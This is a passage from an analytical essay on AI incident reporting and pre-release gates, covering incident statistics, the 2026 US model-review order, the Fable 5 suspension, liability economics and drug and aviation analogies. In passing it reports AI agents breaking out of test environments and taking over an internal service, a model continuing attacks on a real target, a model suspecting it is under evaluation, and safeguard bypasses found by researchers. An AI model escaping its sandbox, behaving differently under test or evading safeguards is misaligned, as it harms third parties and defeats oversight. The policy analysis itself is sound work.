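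Counting the entries is much riskier. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 took 233 incidents for 2024 from the AI Incident Database, 56.4% more than for 2023. It is tempting to conclude that AI became half as dangerous again in a year, but the number of published incidents depends on at least four things:

published incidents = amount of use × true incident rate × share detected × share published

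The use of AI grew quickly in that period, and nobody has a reliable figure for it. The detection and publication of incidents also change. Journalists write more about famous companies and new harms, and may lose interest in voice-cloning fraud once it is common. A monitor that reads mainly English-language news will miss events elsewhere. Editors also add old cases when they have time. The collections can't include what nobody outside knows, so before the disclosures of July 2026 they could not have included the break-ins by Anthropic's models, even though the earliest had happened in January.

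Incident counts can be misleading. For example, a hypothetical developer's agents perform a million tasks in each of two years. In the second year, the developer improves both its models and its monitoring, and it publishes every incident it finds.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| True incidents per 10,000 tasks | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| True incidents | 200 | 120 |
| Share detected | 10% | One third |
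| Incidents published | 20 | 40 |

The true incident rate has fallen by 40%, but the number of published incidents has doubled. If the number of tasks had also doubled, the developer would have published 80 incidents, four times as many as before, even though each agent was safer.

Reports of patient harm in American hospitals may have risen without any increase in harm. The share of harm that staff reported rose from about 14% to about half between the inspector general's two studies. If the studies are comparable and the amount of harm stayed the same, staff would have filed about three and a half times as many reports. Anthropic's count of break-ins likewise rose from three to four only because staff found more transcripts.

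An outside auditor could correct the count by searching the same records independently. Suppose the auditor finds 30 of the invented developer's incidents in each year, and the developer had already found 3 of them in the first year and 10 in the second. This suggests that the developer detected about 10% of incidents in the first year and 33% in the second. Dividing its own counts by these shares gives 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 incidents and 40 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 120. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The first estimate would be very uncertain because it rests on an overlap of only three incidents. The method also fails if both searches miss the same kinds of incidents, for instance because both use the same model to read the transcripts. The overlap is then too large, and the estimate of unfound incidents too low. Despite these limits, a resident assessor could do this, and readers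 would learn more from the result than from another year of press counts.

### Testing whether the fixes worked

A reader can start with the list of corrective actions. Each should have a date, and someone outside the team that made the repair should have checked it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is easy to audit, since the alert logs would show how long each test kept running. A company can technically keep a promise without solving the problem, as xAI may have done with its round-the-clock monitoring of Grok.

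If the fix applies to a model's behaviour, the number of test runs matters. If a model behaves well in all of 300 runs, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. There could then still be up to about 3,000 failures in 300,000 runs. The tests should also differ from the incident that prompted the fix, because the developer may only have taught the model to recognise that incident.

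The clearest sign that a fix has failed is another incident with the same cause. A similar symptom is not enough, since a chatbot can give offensive answers for unrelated reasons. It is also easy to declare success too early. Grok had three incidents traced to its instructions between February and July 2025, or roughly one every two months. If such incidents occurred at random at that rate, the chance of going *t* months without one would be e^(−*t*/2), which is 22% for three months and 5% for six. Three months without an incident after a fix would therefore have been weak evidence that it had worked, while six would have been fairly good evidence, provided people were still looking for incidents.

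A company that is learning from incidents should find them sooner and warn people faster, so delays are more revealing than incident counts. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection in July, but took at least ten days to tell Australia's prime minister about the breach it learned of in August. Its notification was slower after it had published its plan for improvement, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

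The time from event to detection needs more care. A company that starts searching its old records will find old incidents, so its average delay may rise because it is looking harder. Recent incidents can make the average too low. By early December 2026, any November incident that a developer knew about had been found within weeks, while those that would take months to find were still missing from the figures. A better method is to group incidents by the month they happened, wait at least a year, and then compare how many the developer had found within, say, 30 days.

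Last, a reader can ask whether the account survived outside review. This requires a reviewer who saw the raw evidence and was free to disagree in public, so an account that nobody has been able to examine hasn't passed this test, however long it has gone unchallenged. Corrections alone are not a bad sign. Anthropic's September revision made its account more believable because the company explained what it had got wrong and how it had found out. An important fact that emerges only because a journalist, a victim or a court obtained it, as with the wiki, is more worrying.

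All of these tests apply to one company at a time. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether public AI postmortems make incidents less likely to recur, at the company that writes them or anywhere else. Such a study would be difficult because there is no obvious comparison group. Researchers studying breach notification laws could compare states, but only a handful of companies develop the leading AI models, and the same state laws will apply to most of them at once. A more practical design might compare types of failure. Outsiders would run a fixed set of tests on every new model and record whether a failure became rarer across the industry after one developer had explained it in detail, compared with failures that developers had fixed in private. Developers would have to tell the researchers, at least in confidence, which failures they had fixed privately.

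## Choosing between disclosure and gates before release

By late 2026, AI developers and the US government also had several gates meant to stop a faulty model before anyone used it. Most were voluntary, and most applied at release, although some of the year's worst incidents happened during internal testing.

### The gates in late 2026

Developers set many of the gates themselves. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under such policies, a company names capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as the ability to give real help with building a biological weapon. It tests for them and promises stronger safeguards if it finds them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports (Anthropic, 2026).

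A company can also loosen a gate it controls. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally under some conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

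Developers sometimes restrict themselves more than anyone requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to projects including alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

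President Trump created the federal gate on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

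Outsiders can't tell how large those gaps are. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. In October, it was still unclear which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so no outsider is in a position to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments, since they don't depend on developers for money.

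In September, six companies also signed an accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord has no legal force, but its controls cover training as well as release, so on paper they apply at the stage when agents had been breaking out.

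### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

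The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 because of a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government bodies, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch. The company argued that nobody can yet make perfect safeguards, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt their releases. It still supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

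Access returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. If so, the order removed very little danger. This is the company's own account, but the government's letter had given no specifics to compare it with. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, and admits that the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests.

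This was closer to a recall than a gate, but it showed other developers what might happen to them. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. Officials cleared a broad launch about two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) largely agreed, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and after the fact. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully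 require permits without statutory backing. The June order avoided that question by using a power the government already had.

### What gates and reports miss

| | Gate before release | Disclosure after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before the public uses the model | After a failure, if somebody notices it |
| Evidence available | Results of the tests that somebody thought to run | Events in real use, including ones nobody foresaw |
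| Typical errors | Passing a dangerous model or blocking a safe one | Missing an incident, mistaking its cause or warning people too late |
| Main costs | Testing and delay for every model, harmless ones included | Harm to the first victims, then investigation and lawsuits |
| Harm that nobody can undo | A gate can prevent it | Disclosure can only help prevent a repeat |

When a release gate lets a dangerous model through, the victims and headlines make the mistake obvious. Blocking a useful model is a much less visible mistake, because nobody can point to the software flaw it would have found. Officials who fear blame will therefore tend to block too much, while developers racing competitors will tend to block too little.

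Tests also miss behaviour that nobody measures, such as the flattery in the ChatGPT update that passed its launch tests in April 2025. And a model may behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes a good result harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that the model would otherwise have behaved worse.

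A release gate would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during testing and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Because the danger came from running the test, a gate would have to come before a developer gives agents tools and a network connection, and it would have to check whether the environment is sealed. The federal framework applies later and measures a model's cyber capabilities, without checking what its developer has connected it to.

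The thresholds that decide which models face extra rules have a similar problem. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the main thresholds count the computing used in training but not the computing used afterwards. A developer can stay below them and still get more out of a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or make repeated attempts.

Incident reports cover only what somebody has noticed. No reporting law could have revealed Anthropic's January 2026 break-in before staff found the evidence in August.

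### Shavell's analysis

Economists have studied a closely related choice, between safety rules that apply before an accident and liability for harm after it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. Liability often depends on disclosure, because people can't sue over a break-in they have never heard of.

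For the largest AI risks, developers' limited ability to pay and the low chance of a lawsuit both favour gates over liability. No developer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and many people harmed in smaller ways would never trace the harm to a model. Liability costs less to run, because courts deal only with harm that has happened, while a gate delays every model. It also usually makes better use of what companies know, since they know their own products better than officials do, but this is less reassuring than usual here because Anthropic went so long without knowing about its own break-ins.

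The mathematics is in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Under liability, the company considers only what it expects to pay. If *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident and *y* is the company's assets, it minimises:

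*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Under liability, a company takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or couldn't afford the damages. Under regulation, the regulator can't see how much harm each company could cause, so it sets one standard based on the average, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the dangerous ones.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Let *p*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *x*), and suppose two developers could cause harms of 100 and 4,900, which both could afford to pay. The ideal amount of care for a harm of *h* is √*h* − 1, which is 9 for the first developer and 69 for the second. A single standard based on the average harm of 2,500 makes both spend 49. Under liability alone, each spends √(*qh*) − 1. The table gives the combined cost of care and expected harm, which is 158 when both developers take the ideal amount of care.

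| Chance of a lawsuit (*q*) | Standard alone | Liability alone | Both, with the best standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 198 | 230 | 198 |
| 25% | 198 | 198 | 193 |
| 36% | 198 | 179 | 177 |
| 100% | 198 | 158 | 158 |

In this example, a gate is better than liability if victims sue less than a quarter of the time. Better disclosure raises *q* and makes liability more useful. At 25%, the best policy combines a standard of only 9, which suits the safer developer, with liability that leads the other to spend 34. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), the published version of the model, also concludes that using both is generally best. In practice, though, a regulator needs at least a rough idea of the average harm to set the standard, and nobody has a good estimate of that for AI.

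### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failure. The same calculation as for the 300 clean runs earlier gives the highest failure rate, *p*, that the developer can't rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

That is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. If people use the model 100 million times a day:

100,000,000 × 0.0003 = 30,000 failures a day

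This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, that their results are independent, that the testers recognise every failure and that the model behaves the same way outside the test. Real testing seldom meets these conditions. The limit will be too high if testers pick hard cases, and too low if the model behaves better under test. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million runs without a failure. If each were a long agent task costing $5 (an invented figure), the tests would cost $1.5 billion.

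For mild failures, this is a good argument for relying on reports. If there really were 30,000 failures a day and one affected user in 1,000 complained, the developer would have about 30 examples by the end of the first day. It would take some 100,000 more test runs to find as many. The number of failures before a repair is:

failure rate × uses per day × days until repair

Gates reduce the failure rate, monitoring and disclosure shorten the time until repair, and a gradual release reduces the number of uses. If the repair comes after four days, a full launch would produce up to 120,000 failures, while a launch to 1% of users would produce up to 1,200.

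The reasoning does not hold if a single failure is catastrophic. Suppose one use in a billion leads to a disaster. The chance of seeing one in 10,000 tests is about 1 in 100,000. At 100 million uses a day, the chance of at least one within 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. More reporting would not prevent the first disaster either, because there would be nothing to report until it happened. The developer needs another kind of evidence, for instance that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that an outside barrier would stop the disaster.

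When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer count uses or withdraw the model, so a flaw may never be repaired in every copy. Users can also retrain the model, and the original tests don't cover the retrained version. Ansari assessed 20 ways of controlling models in use and found that such retraining removes the controls built into a model, although controls run by an outside platform can survive. A report published after release can still warn potential victims, but the last good opportunity to prevent misuse is before release.

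### Drug approval and surveillance after sale

Drug regulators have combined gates and reports for decades. In the United States, a company tests a new drug on larger and larger groups, usually ending with hundreds or a few thousand patients, and then the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether it can be sold. Once the drug is on sale, the manufacturer must report serious unexpected side effects within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order further studies of drugs already on sale.

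The best-known success of a gate before release is the FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in dozens of countries around 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking its American distributor for better evidence of safety. Elsewhere, the drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. A letter in a British medical journal had added to Kelsey's doubts, so disclosure helped the gate work, even though the letter reported nerve damage in adults rather than birth defects.

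With RotaShield, a vaccine against a severe infant diarrhoea, reports after release revealed a harm that the gate before release had missed. In trials before its approval in August 1998, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, compared with one of about 4,600 others. Chance could easily explain the difference. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 cases, and health officials suspended the vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. The developers of the next two rotavirus vaccines then ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each, largely to check for this harm.

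Reports worked for RotaShield because the obstruction was rare and appeared soon after vaccination. They worked badly for Vioxx, a painkiller on sale from 1999 to 2004 that raised the risk of heart attacks. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it only after a controlled trial made the risk clear. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If a chatbot made many users slightly more likely to stop taking their medicine, the effect would be just as hard to identify from individual complaints. Finding that kind of harm requires comparing users with similar people who don't use the product.

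AI developers can't copy the FDA's timetable for reviewing drugs. A standard review takes around ten months, and the drug stays chemically the same afterwards. A chatbot may be on its third version by then, and its developer can change its instructions overnight. These are reasons for shorter reviews and much heavier surveillance after release, with a new review when a change is large enough to make the old results unreliable.

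### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX passed one of the world's most demanding gates when the FAA certified it in March 2017. The FAA relied partly on Boeing employees authorised to do checks on its behalf. Boeing had added software, known as MCAS, that relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down if that sensor indicated the nose was too high. During development Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

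On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew recovered after another pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, had them switch off the motor that moves the tail. Their maintenance entry on the near miss left out this remedy and some of the most alarming symptoms, so the next crew did not have the information that had saved the first. That crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning, and all 189 people aboard died.

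Boeing and the FAA told airlines about the danger within ten days. Their notices described the symptoms and referred pilots to an existing emergency procedure but did not name the software, which Boeing identified a few days later. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Its crew had switched off the motor, as the procedure required, but could not regain control. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

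Certification failed mainly because the FAA relied on outdated information about the software from the company it was judging. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own tests would have the same weakness. The failure after the first crash is more worrying for supporters of disclosure. The FAA had the information, a forecast of further deaths and the legal power to ground the fleet, but it still treated a notice to pilots as enough. Similarly, in July 2026, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, and staff restarted cybersecurity tests two days later. Reports need to be paired with a rule, agreed in advance, for when operations must stop and what evidence will allow them to resume.

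With Fable 5, the government made the opposite choice and stopped a product immediately, on what seems to have been thin evidence. A published threshold might have led to a better decision in both cases.

### The case for gates, for disclosure and for both

People who favour gates argue that some harms can't be undone and that the people who would suffer them never agreed to the risk. A developer under pressure from rivals is also badly placed to judge its own model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong. His company's delay shows the limits of relying on willingness alone, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The AI Kill Switch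 Act, proposed in Congress, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene.

Those who put rapid disclosure first think officials will guess wrong about which risks matter. Laseter, the business professor, told Buie-Moltz that AI is changing too quickly for familiar kinds of oversight, and that testing can expose risks neither companies nor regulators expected. He would make disclosure and joint repair the main aim of policy. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that licensing can protect established companies from new competitors, while standards that grow out of experience can adapt. This argument works well for the many failures that are visible and repairable, but poorly for disasters, where the lesson comes only after severe harm, and for harms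 that never come to light.

Some people support using both disclosure and gates before release because each has weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues want both more openness about testing before release and reports of harm afterwards, because even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, combines risk-management rules and independent audits with incident reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has called voluntary reports insufficient. According to LawAI, he wants mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

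The case for using both disclosure and gates seems the strongest, but it leaves open where the gates should be strict. The strictest gates make sense before steps that nobody can reverse, such as releasing the weights of a highly capable model, and before tests that could reach other people's computers. For a change to a chatbot's tone, a light check and a quick way to undo it would probably do more good than a month's review. The Center for American Progress also wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and subject to court review, which would have given Anthropic a way to challenge the June order.

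### How reports can feed gates

Engineers can turn a good incident report into a release test. They would rebuild the conditions of the incident in a sealed environment, confirm that the old model still fails there, and then run each new model through variations of those conditions.

Testing a new model in situations taken from incident reports makes rare failures easier to catch. Suppose a model misbehaves once in a million ordinary uses, but a report identifies a situation in which it does so 45% of the time, the rate at which Mythos 5 continued against a real target in Anthropic's reruns. If a new model had the same fault, its chance of getting through 20 runs of that situation without misbehaving would be 0.55²⁰, or less than 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand random tests would probably miss the fault. The method works only for failures that someone has found and described in enough detail to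 reproduce, which is another reason to include the prompt and the tools in a postmortem.

The repair of Fable 5 went roughly as follows: Amazon's researchers found a weakness, Anthropic built a filter against it, and government testers examined the filter. Anthropic and several partners are now drafting a common scale that would score weaknesses by how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack they help, how easy they are to use, and how easily others could discover them. Officials could then let developers repair minor weaknesses and reserve withdrawal for serious ones.

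Without one, a strict gate can discourage the reports it depends on. In June, Anthropic lost two products for almost three weeks because of a finding it considered minor. A developer that saw this may look less hard for weaknesses or describe them more vaguely. In the invented model of a developer's decision, disclosure was worthwhile if the chance of being found out was above 0.32. Suppose a withdrawal doubles the loss from an incident to 200, whether the company discloses the incident or others discover it. The threshold becomes (200 − 20) ÷ (200 + 150) ≈ 0.51, so a company that thinks it has a 40% chance of being found out would now stay silent.

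A safe harbour or a heavier penalty for concealment could offset a company's incentive to hide incidents that might block a release, but a gate that ignored reported problems to encourage reporting would be useless. An AI version of NASA's reporting system could send near misses to an office with no power over releases. The officials who approve releases could probably identify the company behind an anonymised report, so the office would do better to give them a test based on the near miss and withhold the original report.
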